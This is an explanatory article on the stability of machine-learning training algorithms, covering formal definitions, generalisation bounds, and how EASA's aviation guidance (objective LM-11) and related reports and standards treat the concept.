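# Learning-algorithm stability as a safety objective: what can be measured and what can be proved

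## What does it mean for a training algorithm to be stable?

A training algorithm is stable if small changes to its training data produce only small changes in the model it returns. A developer who deletes one photograph out of a million, or corrects one wrong label, and retrains will get nearly the same model. With an unstable algorithm, the same correction may change the model's answers on inputs that have little to do with the altered example. Statisticians began to study stability in the 1970s because it affects how well a model's performance on its training data predicts its performance on new data. European aviation safety guidance now calls for applicants to analyse it.

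Stability matters partly because any training set is somewhat arbitrary. If the developer had collected the data a week later, some of the examples would have been different. When a model depends heavily on which examples happened to be included, tests of it are poor evidence about the next model the same procedure produces.

### The algorithm as a function

Learning theorists treat the whole training procedure as a function, A, that takes a training set S of m examples, z₁ to z_m, and outputs a model, A(S). Usually each example z is a pair (x, y), an input and its correct answer, and the model is a function from inputs to answers. A includes everything the developer fixes in advance, such as the architecture and the number of training steps, so changing the number of steps produces a different algorithm, which may be more or less stable.

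Training usually involves chance as well. A neural network starts from random weights, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train one, makes many small updates, each computed from a few randomly chosen examples. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) gives A a second input r, which stands for all the random choices in a run. In practice r is the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Together S and r determine the model A(S, r).

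The loss ℓ(A(S), z) scores a model by how badly it does on a test point z, which may be any possible example, in the training set or not. For a classifier, the loss is often 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For a model that predicts a number, it may be the absolute error, which is the distance between the prediction and y. Two training sets S and S′ are neighbouring data sets if they differ in one example, and stability concerns how far apart A(S) and A(S′) can be.

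### Other properties with the same name

Engineers also use "stability" for properties of a finished model or a single training run, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one property for evidence about another.

A trained model is stable if it gives similar outputs for similar inputs, such as a photograph of a runway and a slightly darkened copy. A learning algorithm A is stable if training it on two slightly different datasets, S and S′, produces models A(S) and A(S′) that give similar outputs for the same input. Neither property implies the other. Suppose an algorithm counts the training examples with label 1 and returns a model that answers "no" to every input if the count is even and "yes" to every input if it is odd. Each model is stable because it ignores its input, but the algorithm is unstable because correcting a single training label reverses every answer. Conversely, an algorithm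 that ignores its training set and always returns the same jagged function is stable, but that function may give very different outputs for nearly identical inputs.

A training run has converged numerically when its weights stop changing. An unstable algorithm can still produce runs that converge. *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* (Breiman, 1996) gives the example of choosing the best k predictor variables for a linear regression. The computer may find the exact optimum for every data set, yet changing one data case can change that optimum greatly. Conversely, an algorithm that stops before its first update is stable without converging, because the weights it returns don't depend on any training example.

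Barber and Samworth (2026) mention further uses in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*: the sensitivity of a Bayesian analysis to its prior assumptions and of an optimisation problem to its starting point.

### Four choices behind every definition

Learning-algorithm stability has no single definition. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, complain that the definitions in the literature are not always comparable, because a "small change" to the data and the "amount of change" in the output can each mean several things. A definition has to specify which change to the data counts, what to compare afterwards, whether the claim covers the worst case or an average, and how the random seed is treated.

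The simplest change to the data is to delete one example. One can also replace it. If the replacement is a fresh draw from the same source, this is resampling, and if it is a wrong or hostile value, it is corruption. Barber and Samworth cover all of these with one formula. They draw a pair (Z, Z′), the original data and the altered data, from a joint distribution P, and for an algorithm whose output is a number between 0 and 1 they define

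β²_P(A) = E[(A(Z) − A(Z′))²],

the mean squared difference between the two outputs. The analyst picks P to match the worry at hand, say one random deletion, or a random handful of entries overwritten with bad values.

An algorithm that is stable under deletion of a training example is also stable under replacement, but the converse is false. Bousquet and Elisseeff observed in *Stability and Generalization* (2002) that if deleting any one example changes the loss by at most β at every test point, then replacing one changes it by at most 2β, because a replacement is a deletion followed by an addition. The converse fails for an algorithm that returns one fixed model when the number of examples is even and a different one when it is odd, since every deletion changes the model and no replacement does. For weaker definitions of stability, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the deletion and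 replacement versions as incomparable in general.

A definition of stability must also specify whether to compare weights, predictions, losses at particular points, or overall error rates. Comparing weights can raise a false alarm, since reordering a neural network's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions. Comparing overall error rates can miss a real problem. In *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, Kutin and Niyogi (2002) constructed a rule that copies a training example's label to any input within a tiny distance d of it and answers 1 everywhere else. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, there are 100 training examples, d is 0.00001, and the correct answer is −1 for 30% of inputs. Swapping one example changes the model's answers on at most 0.004% of inputs, so the rule is extremely stable as measured by overall error. Yet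 it makes no errors on its training data and errs on at least 29.8% of new inputs. Overall error also doesn't show where a model fails, which matters for safety because two models with the same 5% error rate may fail on entirely different inputs.

A worst-case claim covers every test point and every pair of neighbouring data sets, including ones nobody would ever collect, so it describes the algorithm alone. An average claim weights data sets and test points by their probability, so it describes the algorithm together with a data distribution and a sample size. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, make this explicit by calling the triple of algorithm, distribution and sample size stable or unstable. Barber and Samworth's version of deletion combines the two kinds of claim by taking one fixed data set, which an adversary may have chosen, and averaging only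 over which example is removed.

The seed is the easiest choice to overlook. If the two runs use independent seeds, they will generally differ even when S and S′ are identical, and the measured change mixes the effect of the data with the effect of chance. Elisseeff and colleagues therefore use the same r for both runs. They also treat the deleted example as an empty slot, so that all the other random choices stay in place. Otherwise, a program that shuffles 99 examples may put them in a quite different order from the one it gives 100 examples, even with the same seed. Kim and Barber also fix the seed in their main definition and treat independent seeds as an alternative. A shared seed is better for isolating the influence of the data, while independent seeds are closer to what a developer sees when retraining from scratch.

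### Uniform, on-average and (ε, δ)-stability

An algorithm has uniform stability β if

sup |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ β,

where "sup" (supremum) stands for the largest value, or the limit of the largest values, that the difference takes over all neighbouring data sets S and S′ and all test points z. Bousquet and Elisseeff stated the definition for deletion, Kutin and Niyogi for replacement. The number β normally depends on m, and Bousquet and Elisseeff reserve the word "stable" for algorithms whose β shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Doubling the data then halves the cap on any one example's influence.

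Uniform stability is too strict a requirement for models that give only yes-or-no answers. Kutin and Niyogi point out that if an algorithm producing such models has uniform stability β below 1, it must return the same model for every training set of a given size. Because the loss is either 0 or 1, any change smaller than 1 must be zero, so replacing one example never alters any answer. Replacing examples one at a time can turn any training set into any other of the same size, so they must all produce the same model. Even a majority vote fails the requirement. With 100 recorded votes, deleting one can change the winner only if the votes split exactly 50 to 50, which happens about 8% of the time for fair coin tosses. But uniform stability depends on the worst case, in which the answer reverses completely. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem for classifiers that compute a real-valued score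 and then apply a threshold, by measuring the stability of the score.

On-average stability replaces the supremum with an expectation:

E |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ β,

where chance draws both the training set and the test point from the data distribution. Bousquet and Elisseeff call the deletion form of this hypothesis stability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a weaker average that drops the absolute value and measures the loss only at the replacement example, which makes it equal to the expected gap between performance on new data and on training data.

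Dropping the absolute value lets increases and decreases cancel, which can hide large changes. One of their examples is a rule for predicting results that are always 0 or 1. It returns the majority result if the majority is clear. If the count is close to even, it returns 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even. For fair coin tosses, deleting any single 1 from a close count flips the prediction. As the sample grows, the signed average change under deletion goes to zero, but the average size of the change does not fall below about a quarter.

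(ε, δ)-stability puts two numbers on a statement about predictions. Let μ_n be the model trained on n examples, and let μ_{n−1} be the model trained with the same seed after the removal of one of them. In Kim and Barber's definition the algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable if, at a new random input X,

P( |μ_n(X) − μ_{n−1}(X)| > ε ) ≤ δ.

This definition requires that removing one example change the prediction by more than ε with probability at most δ, so it allows large changes if they are rare enough.

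If the definitions consider the same kind of change to the data, uniform stability implies on-average stability with the same β, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. If a deletion moves the prediction by at most β on average, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a change above ε by β/ε, which gives (ε, δ)-stability with δ = β/ε. For example, if the average change is 0.01, the chance of a change above 0.1 is at most 10%. Conversely, if predictions lie between 0 and 1, (ε, δ)-stability implies that the average change is at most ε + δ.

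The catch in these conversions is that on-average stability measures changes in loss, while (ε, δ)-stability measures changes in predictions. If the correct value is 5, predictions of 4 and 6 have the same absolute error, so the prediction can change without changing the loss. This can't happen with two classes and a right-or-wrong loss, because the loss then changes exactly when the prediction does.

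### A mean and a nearest neighbour

An algorithm that predicts the mean of its training data for every new case is a simple example of stability. If the data are 100 numbers between 0 and 1, replacing one number changes the mean by the difference between the old and new numbers divided by 100, which is at most 0.01. Deleting a number changes the mean by the distance between that number and the mean of the other 99, again divided by 100, which is also at most 0.01. These limits hold for every such data set and every test point, but they depend on the range of the data. A stray value of 1,000 could move the mean by about 10.

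One-nearest-neighbour classification, by contrast, stores 100 labelled points and gives each new point the label of the closest stored one. If a stored point at 0.50 has label 1 and the closest stored points on either side, at 0.49 and 0.51, have label 0, then every new input between 0.495 and 0.505 gets label 1. Replacing the point at 0.50 with one far away changes the label for all those inputs to 0. The loss on a test point there can jump from 0 to 1, so the uniform stability is as bad as it can be.

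However, the change is confined to a small neighbourhood and is tiny on average. Elisseeff and colleagues explain why. Each stored point has its own region, the inputs closer to it than to any other stored point, and deleting the point can alter answers only inside that region. The 100 regions cover all inputs, so their probabilities add up to 1. The examples all come from the same distribution, and no position in the list is special, so each region has an expected probability of 1/100. The average change in loss after a deletion is therefore at most 0.01. A replacement can disturb both the old point's region and the new one's, so the average change is at most 0.02. Devroye and Wagner (1979) showed in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates* that if the decision depends on the k nearest of n points, a deletion changes it with probability at most k/n, which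 is 5% for five neighbours and 100 points.

| One deletion from 100 examples | Sample mean, absolute error | One-nearest-neighbour, right-or-wrong loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible change in loss | at most 0.01 | 1 |
| Average change in loss | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 |
| (ε, δ)-stability | (0.01, 0) | (ε, 0.01) for any ε from 0 up to, but not including, 1 |

The average change is 0.01 for both algorithms, but it is distributed differently across predictions. The mean may shift every prediction slightly, while nearest neighbour leaves almost all predictions unchanged and completely reverses the rest. Someone concerned about rare failures would want to know which of these patterns an average describes.

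### Where the idea came from

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trace the idea of stability to Jacques Hadamard, who recognised in 1902 that certain mathematical problems are well posed only if their solutions are stable. Stability entered the study of learning through the practical problem of estimating a classifier's error rate without setting aside test data. One method, the leave-one-out estimate, is to train on all the examples but one, check the prediction for that one, and repeat this for every example.

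Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, proved that for rules that use only the k nearest stored points, the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate is at most a constant divided by n, whatever the data distribution. The older approach of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which measures the size of the family of functions that an algorithm searches, gives no bound here because that size is infinite for nearest-neighbour rules. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, then proved that for any rule that ignores the order of its examples, the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate is at most 1/(2n) plus three times the probability that deleting one example changes the decision. That probability is a measure of stability, which Kearns and Ron named hypothesis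 stability in 1999.

Breiman, who came to the subject from data analysis, called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can make large changes in the resulting predictors. He deliberately left this definition informal, and listed decision trees and neural networks among the unstable methods. He classed ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and k-nearest-neighbour regression as stable, although the one-nearest-neighbour classifier fails the uniform definition as badly as any algorithm can.

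Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002 and proved it for a large class of methods that penalise complexity, including support vector machines. The same year, Kutin and Niyogi objected that the condition was too restrictive because several natural algorithms violate it, and they described which of twelve weaker and stronger variants imply others.

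## What do safety regulators ask for, and why?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts Europe's civil aviation safety rules, asks companies to analyse the stability of the learning algorithms behind their safety-related systems. This is Objective LM-11 (LM stands for learning management) in EASA's March 2024 guidance document. The objective is one sentence long and sets no pass mark.

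### From checking code to checking learning

Tests cover only a small share of the situations that critical aviation software may encounter, so to show that the software is safe, engineers also write down requirements, trace the code back to them and verify each stage of the work. This practice, called development assurance, does not work well for neural networks. The rule by which a network recognises a runway comes from the training data and the learning algorithm, so engineers have no line of code to trace back to a requirement.

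EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, worked on this problem from July 2019 to March 2020. EASA called their joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), a first major step towards defining "learning assurance". Learning assurance is the planned work a developer does to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The developer must also show that the resulting system meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust.

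Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the sequel to that report, describe the process at its centre. Conventional development follows a V: engineers work down from system requirements to code and back up through tests at each level. Learning assurance adds a second V, one for producing the trained model and one for putting it on the aircraft, and together they form a W. For a camera system that finds runways, the steps would run roughly as follows:

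1. Engineers state what the system must do and in which conditions.
2. They collect and label images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the candidate architectures, the metrics and the training environment.
4. They train models and compare them on the validation set until one performs well enough.
5. They evaluate that model on the test set, which played no part in training, and study its failures.
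6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
7. They check that the converted model has kept its properties and that it runs within its limits on time and memory.
8. They verify independently that the data were right and rightly used, and that the whole system meets its original requirements.

EASA puts LM-11 in step 5, learning process verification. Most of that step concerns the one model the developer has chosen. LM-11 also concerns the models that the same procedure would have produced from slightly different data. To examine those models, the developer usually has to run the training again.

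### LM-11 and the objectives beside it

The 2020 report named fluctuations in the training data, such as replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors, as a source of instability. EASA turned this into an objective in its first Concept Paper (December 2021), which called for "an analysis on the stability of the algorithms and of the trained model". The stability of an algorithm and the stability of a trained model are different properties, but the evidence EASA suggested for this objective concerned only the training data. Sensor noise came under a separate objective on robustness.

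In Issue 02 of the Concept Paper (March 2024), EASA gave each property its own objective:

| Objective | What the applicant should provide | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms" | The training data, and chance and settings in training | The inputs used to compare the models |
| LM-12 | "the verification of the stability of the trained model" | The inputs, through expected disturbances such as sensor noise | The model |
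| LM-13 | "the verification of the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" | The inputs, through extreme, unfamiliar or hostile cases | The model |

LM-12 must cover the whole operational design domain, the range of conditions the component is designed for, such as particular kinds of weather and light. LM-12 and LM-13 are also worded more strongly than LM-11, because they require the applicant to perform and document a verification, while LM-11 requires only an analysis.

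For each objective, EASA adds "anticipated means of compliance", which describe the evidence it currently thinks would suffice. For LM-12 it names the kinds of test case, which are nominal cases, singular points, and edge and corner cases. For LM-13 it adds inputs from outside the design domain and adversarial inputs, and it considers mathematical verification tools promising. For LM-11 it only lists possible sources of instability, which are the three kinds of data fluctuation from 2020, random initialisation, optimisation methods and hyperparameter tuning (the choice of settings such as the size of each update). EASA considers that managing their effects will help to demonstrate both the stability of the algorithm and the repeatability of the learning process. It doesn't specify how many times to retrain, how much data to change, what to compare or how much change is too much. Under LM-02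 the applicant sets acceptable levels in advance for "model robustness and stability metrics". However, EASA advises that the disturbance used for the stability levels should represent the operational design domain, which suits LM-12 better than LM-11.

The listed sources of instability also change different parts of A(S, r). A labelling error changes the training set S, a new random initialisation changes the seed r, and a different optimiser or hyperparameter changes the algorithm A. An applicant who varies all of these at once won't know how much of the measured instability comes from the data. However, if the procedure tunes its own hyperparameters on the data, the tuning is part of A, and every retraining should repeat it, because a slightly different training set may lead to different settings.

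Repeatability and stability are different properties, although EASA mentions them together. A developer can often make training perfectly repeatable by fixing the random seed and avoiding operations whose results vary from run to run. This doesn't show that the algorithm is stable, because the algorithm that counts labels and answers according to whether the count is odd or even is also perfectly repeatable, yet unstable.

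EASA comes closest to describing a method under another objective, LM-07-SL, where it asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible. The techniques it suggests include the bootstrap, which trains on random resamples of the data, and the jackknife, which leaves out examples in turn. An applicant could use the same retrained models for LM-11.

Issue 02 is not binding. EASA describes it as a set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, although it may apply the material to an individual certification project through a Certification Review Item. In airworthiness, EASA will at first accept supervised learning only in components below the two most critical assurance levels, A and B, partly because some of the demanding objectives do not yet have means of compliance.

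### Why instability matters for safety

Much of the evidence in learning assurance is about the data and the procedure. For example, a developer shows that the images represent the intended conditions and that nearly all the labels are right. This evidence supports the trained model only if small defects in the data have small effects on the model. In a set of 100,000 images, a 0.5% label error rate means 500 wrong labels. An auditor can reasonably accept a few hundred scattered errors if the algorithm is stable, but learns little from 99.5% of the labels being right if a single error can change the model's answers for a whole class of landings.

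The same is true of chance differences in data collection. Suppose the flights that gathered the images encountered haze on only two days, and the model's behaviour in haze depends on a dozen images from one of those days. Flying in a different week would have produced a different model. The developer's argument that the data came from the right places in the right proportions would have applied equally well to both models, so it cannot show which is safe.

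A large, independent test set measures the error rate of a frozen model equally well whether or not the training process was stable, and EASA asks for such a test in LM-09. But very low failure rates are impractical to verify by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one case in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure. When failures are too rare to test for, a regulator has to rely more on confidence in the training process, and an unstable process provides less of it.

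Stability also matters in practice because models are retrained. EASA expects development to be iterative, with developers correcting data or changing settings when a model falls short. It does not currently accept systems that keep learning in operation, so updating a model through learning after entry into service also means training a new one and freezing it. What engineers and pilots learned from studying an earlier version applies to the next only if the two behave alike. If the old version performed poorly on wet runways and the new one performs poorly in low sun, crews who know the old one's weaknesses will watch for the wrong problem, even if the overall error rate is unchanged.

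A stable algorithm may still produce a bad model. If every collection flight took place in summer, the algorithm will reliably produce a model trained without any examples of snow. LM-11 therefore makes sense only alongside the objectives on data quality and performance.

### The MLEAP definition and its gaps

EASA left it to others to turn the objective into mathematics. The fullest attempt is the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a two-year project that EASA commissioned with European Union research funding. The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, a company that sells a verification tool for neural networks. Let D and D′ be two training sets, F the training algorithm, T a test set, and P a function that measures a model's performance on T. The algorithm is stable if

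|D ∩ D′| > N  ⇒  ‖P(F(D), T) − P(F(D′), T)‖ < ε.

In words, if the two training sets share more than N examples, the performance of the two resulting models must differ by less than ε. The consortium compares performance because training is partly random, which makes the models' weights a poor measure of how different they are. That is sensible, but the formula has problems in how it treats both the data and the models.

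N sets a minimum on how many examples the training sets share, but does not limit how much they differ. With N = 1,000, two sets of 100,000 images may share 1,001 images and differ in the other 98,999. D′ could then consist almost entirely of blank pictures, and only an algorithm that makes little use of its data could satisfy the condition for a small ε. Raising N to 99,998 does not fully fix this, because the formula does not fix the size of the sets. D′ could contain 99,999 of the original images and a million bad ones. To limit the difference, the definition would have to give both sets the same size n and require them to share at least n − k examples. With k = 1, they would be neighbouring data sets in the usual sense.

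The formula also misses two of the three data fluctuations that EASA lists, labelling errors and added noise. It covers only the replacement of data points. The consortium defines a training set as a collection of inputs without their labels, so a labelling error leaves D unchanged. Treating each example as an input with its label would fix this. Added noise is harder to accommodate. If a camera fault adds faint noise to every image, D and D′ have no image in common, so the condition on the left fails and the formula allows the performance to change by any amount.

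The formula also leaves out random initialisation, because F depends only on the training set. If each run uses a new seed, ε has to cover the effects of both chance and the data, while fixing the seed excludes chance from the formula.

The requirement is too weak in how it compares models. Suppose two classifiers each get 95% of 10,000 test images right, so each makes 500 mistakes. If they share no mistakes, they disagree on 1,000 images, or 10% of the test set. Yet their difference in accuracy is zero, so the pair satisfies the definition for every positive ε. This case matters most to a safety engineer because the two classifiers fail on entirely different images.

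The notation would allow a better measure, in which P returns a list showing whether the model got each test image right and the double bars give the share of entries on which two lists differ. For the two classifiers above, this would give 10% rather than zero. The consortium instead suggests overall measures such as bias, variance, robustness and relevance (which inputs most influence an output).

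Variance is the closest of these to stability. For a fixed input x, the consortium defines it as the mean squared distance between a model's prediction and the average prediction, taken over the models that F would produce from all possible training sets of size n. It then averages this over x. Unlike accuracy, variance reflects changes in predictions that leave the error rate the same. But it measures the effect of redrawing the whole training set, a much larger change than correcting a few labels. For example, if 100 numbers are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, replacing one moves their mean by at most 0.01, whereas the standard deviation of the mean over complete redraws is about 0.03. EASA describes variance differently under LM-08, as the statistical variance of the error on the training data, which need not involve a second training run.

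The definition applies to every pair of training sets that share enough examples, so a few retrainings can refute a claim of stability but cannot confirm it. The applicant must also choose N and ε, and the consortium proposes no values for them.

### Which methods can provide the evidence?

The MLEAP Consortium sorted the available methods into three families and, before running its experiments, judged what each could do:

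| Family | Examples | Stability of the learning algorithm | Stability of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Performance metrics computed on test data | Suitable | Suitable |
| Formal | Solvers, abstract interpretation, optimisation | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Empirical | Field trials, people judging outputs, benchmarks | Not suitable | Usable, with limited confidence |

Here, "empirical" covers only methods that rely at some level on human expertise and judgement, such as trying out a complete system in realistic conditions. Retraining a model many times and comparing the scores counts as statistical, although it is an experiment in the ordinary sense.

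The argument against field trials and human judging is that they require a finished system with a frozen model, so they can show how that model behaves but not how models trained on other data would behave. In a more detailed table, the consortium gives benchmarking a modest positive grade for algorithm stability, which conflicts with the rating of the family of methods it belongs to. The modest grade is easier to defend, because a developer can run several retrained models through the same benchmark.

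Formal methods prove properties of a program mathematically. A solver encodes all the computations of a trained network as constraints, then checks whether any input in a given region could change the output. Abstract interpretation passes a whole region of inputs through the network layer by layer and computes a region that contains every possible output. Both are demanding even for one pass through one network, and training consists of a very large number of passes and updates. The consortium reviewed ten verification tools and found none applicable to algorithm stability, giving as its reason that the training algorithm is "still probably too large". One of the ten tools is made by Numalis, a consortium member, which therefore had no commercial motive for the negative verdict.

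This verdict concerns software tools that analyse a particular program, not theorems about a type of algorithm, such as Bousquet and Elisseeff's proof that support vector machines are uniformly stable. An applicant whose algorithm meets the assumptions of such a theorem could reasonably include the theorem in the analysis under LM-11.

Statistical methods remain, largely because they need only some trained models and a test set. For this purpose, the consortium grades root mean squared error, the confusion matrix, Cohen's kappa and some other measures above mean absolute error and balanced accuracy. Most of these measures compare one model with the correct answers, so, like accuracy, they can miss disagreements between models. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance, so a developer can instead use it to compare two models' answers directly. The consortium also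 tried the statistical approach on a small model that classifies craters, and its accuracy varied widely as training images were removed. Such trials provide evidence for certification only about the changes that were tested.

### A standard that uses the same word for something else

International standards offer little help with LM-11. Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks, defines a "stability property", which expresses how far a network's output stays the same when its inputs vary over a specified domain. This is the stability of a trained model. As the MLEAP Consortium explains, the assessment in part 1 begins after training. It has six steps: state the robustness goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the outcome, interpret it, and decide whether the system has met the goals. No step involves a second training run. In the consortium's comparison of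 the EASA and ISO/IEC frameworks, the ISO/IEC entry for learning-algorithm stability is blank.

A supplier could therefore honestly report that its network satisfies a stability criterion under ISO/IEC 24029 and still have no evidence for LM-11, because that evidence would count towards LM-12. The consortium adds to the risk of confusion by pairing EASA's "variance" with the ISO/IEC notions of stability and sensitivity. By the consortium's own definitions, variance describes how the output for a fixed input changes with the training set, while the ISO/IEC properties describe how a fixed model's output changes with the input. The gap arises because the standard starts at a later point in the life of a model. It can hardly be due to a lack of contact between the two groups, since Numalis edits the 24029 series.

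### The rules since 2024

In November 2025 EASA began turning its guidance into rules with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers data-driven AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a further proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to each field of aviation. Its list of regulations to amend includes those on aircrew, air traffic controllers and aerodromes. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

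EASA has also drafted a successor to Issue 02, Proposed Issue 03, and opened it to ten weeks of consultation. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems with little or no human involvement. EASA (2026) still listed it as a proposal in a paper for a conference of aviation directors in September. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post of 4 June on the opening chapters, describes the draft as just published. It reports that the draft keeps learning assurance and the W-shaped process, and would allow off-the-shelf models, including large language models, under strict limits on criticality. LM-11 would be hard to meet for such models, because a company that buys a finished model usually has neither the data nor the means to retrain it.

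Neither EASA's summary of the NPA nor the blog post mentions the stability of learning algorithms. Neither covers individual objectives, though, so the omission doesn't show whether EASA has kept LM-11. The March 2024 wording reliably shows what EASA wanted then, but an applicant should check it against the newer drafts before using it.

The same caution applies to ARP6983/ED-324, the machine-learning standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing together. In Issue 02, EASA planned to use their work to help complete its means of compliance. If the standard contains a procedure for testing algorithm stability, that procedure may matter more to applicants than the single sentence of LM-11. Otherwise, applicants will have to keep designing their own.

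Article 15 of the AI Act has no equivalent of LM-11. It requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. A regulator could read "consistently" as covering successive retrained versions, but two versions that are equally accurate and fail in different ways might well satisfy it. The article treats altered training data mainly as a security matter, calling for measures against data poisoning where appropriate. An unstable algorithm is more vulnerable to poisoning, but that provision does not cover ordinary labelling mistakes, which are far more common than attacks.

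## What does stability guarantee, and what does it leave open?

A stable learning algorithm produces a model whose average loss on the training data is close to its expected loss on new data from the same source. If this difference, called the generalisation gap, is small, a developer can use training results to predict the model's performance on new data from that source. That performance can still be poor, and the guarantee does not cover conditions that the data source never produced.

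### Swapping one training example

Averaged over training sets, the generalisation gap exactly equals a measure of stability. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved this in 2002. The argument has four steps:

1. Draw a training set S of m examples and one more example, z′, from the same distribution. The model A(S) did not train on z′, so its average loss on z′ over all such draws is the expected loss on new data.
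2. Pick one training example, zᵢ, at random and replace it with z′. Call the new training set S′.
3. Compare the loss of A(S) on zᵢ with the loss of A(S′) on z′. In both cases the example belongs to the model's own training set, and the other m − 1 examples are the same. Since zᵢ and z′ come from the same distribution, exchanging them changes no probabilities, so the two losses have the same average. That average is the expected loss on training data.
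4. Subtract the loss in step 3 from the loss in step 1.

The result is

E[loss on new data − loss on training data] = E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S′), z′)].

The right-hand side is how much the loss at z′ falls, on average, when the training set includes z′. For example, suppose an algorithm predicts the mean of 100 numbers drawn from a distribution with variance 1, and the loss is squared error. The expected loss at z′ is 1.01 if z′ is not among the 100 numbers and 0.99 if it is, so the expected gap is 0.02.

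The identity uses the change in loss at z′ itself, so small changes at other test points don't bound the generalisation gap. With Kutin and Niyogi's label-copying rule, swapping one training example alters almost none of the answers, so the loss at an unrelated test point hardly ever changes. But when z′ enters the training set, the rule's error rate at z′ falls from at least 29.8% to zero, so the gap is at least 29.8 percentage points. Uniform stability β bounds the change in loss at every test point, including z′, so the expected gap is at most β in either direction.

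### From the average gap to the gap of one model

A developer usually has one training set and one model, and a gap that averages zero may still be large for that model. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore proved a bound that holds with high probability. For a loss between 0 and 1 and an algorithm with uniform stability β under replacement, their argument shows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

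loss on new data ≤ training loss + β + (2mβ + 1) √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

In the proof, replacing one of the m independently drawn examples changes the loss on new data by at most β and the average training loss by at most β + 1/m, so it changes the gap by at most 2β + 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, then limits how far the gap is likely to rise above its mean, and the replace-one identity shows that the mean is at most β.

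Bousquet and Elisseeff also derived a bound from average-case stability, but it weakens quickly as the required confidence rises. Suppose there are a million training examples and deleting one changes the loss by at most one millionth. At 99% confidence, the gap is at most 0.008 if that limit holds in the worst case and at most 0.025 if it holds only on average. If the chance that the bound fails must be below one in a million, the bounds rise to 0.013 and 2.5 respectively. The last bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, because the gap cannot exceed 1.

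The 2002 worst-case bound is tight when β shrinks in proportion to 1/m, but many algorithms are less stable than that. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, point out that for two standard methods, penalised training and gradient descent on smooth convex problems, the settings with the lowest expected loss have β of about 1/√m. The bound is then vacuous for a training set of any size.

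Feldman and Vondrák had already reduced the main term from β√m to √β in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018). In 2019 they reduced it to β times logarithmic factors. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the proof and removed a further logarithmic term. Leaving out constant factors, the old and new limits on the gap are:

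- 2002: (β√m + 1/√m) √ln(1/δ)
- 2019: β ln(m) ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/m)

With a million examples, β = 0.001 and δ = 1%, the first expression is about 2.1, which is uninformative, and the second is about 0.066, which would be informative.

The 0.066 figure is not certified, though, because it omits the large constants from the proofs. With those constants included, the new bound is about 10 and the old one about 3 at a million examples, so both are vacuous. The new bound scales better. If β is again equal to 1/√m, it falls to about 0.18 at ten billion examples, while the old bound is still about 3.

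Bousquet and colleagues explain why the 2002 proof gives such a loose bound. The generalization gap is an average of m terms, one for each training example. The proof would give the same bound even if all these terms rose and fell together, but with a stable algorithm they are only weakly correlated, so their fluctuations largely cancel.

There is little room for further improvement. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proved that uniform stability alone cannot guarantee a gap smaller than the order of β + 1/√m. The 1/√m term remains even for a model that ignores its training data, because any finite sample gives an imperfect estimate of the model's loss. Making β much smaller than 1/√m therefore hardly improves the bound on the gap, as *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) observes. Extra stability can still help bound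 how much worse the model is than the best one available.

### Stability and learnability

Stability also distinguishes problems that some algorithm can learn from problems that none can. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved this in Vladimir Vapnik's general learning setting, where an algorithm chooses from a set of candidate models and the loss may be any bounded function of the model and the example. A problem is learnable if some algorithm's expected loss approaches the lowest achievable loss as the amount of data grows, at a rate that holds for every data distribution.

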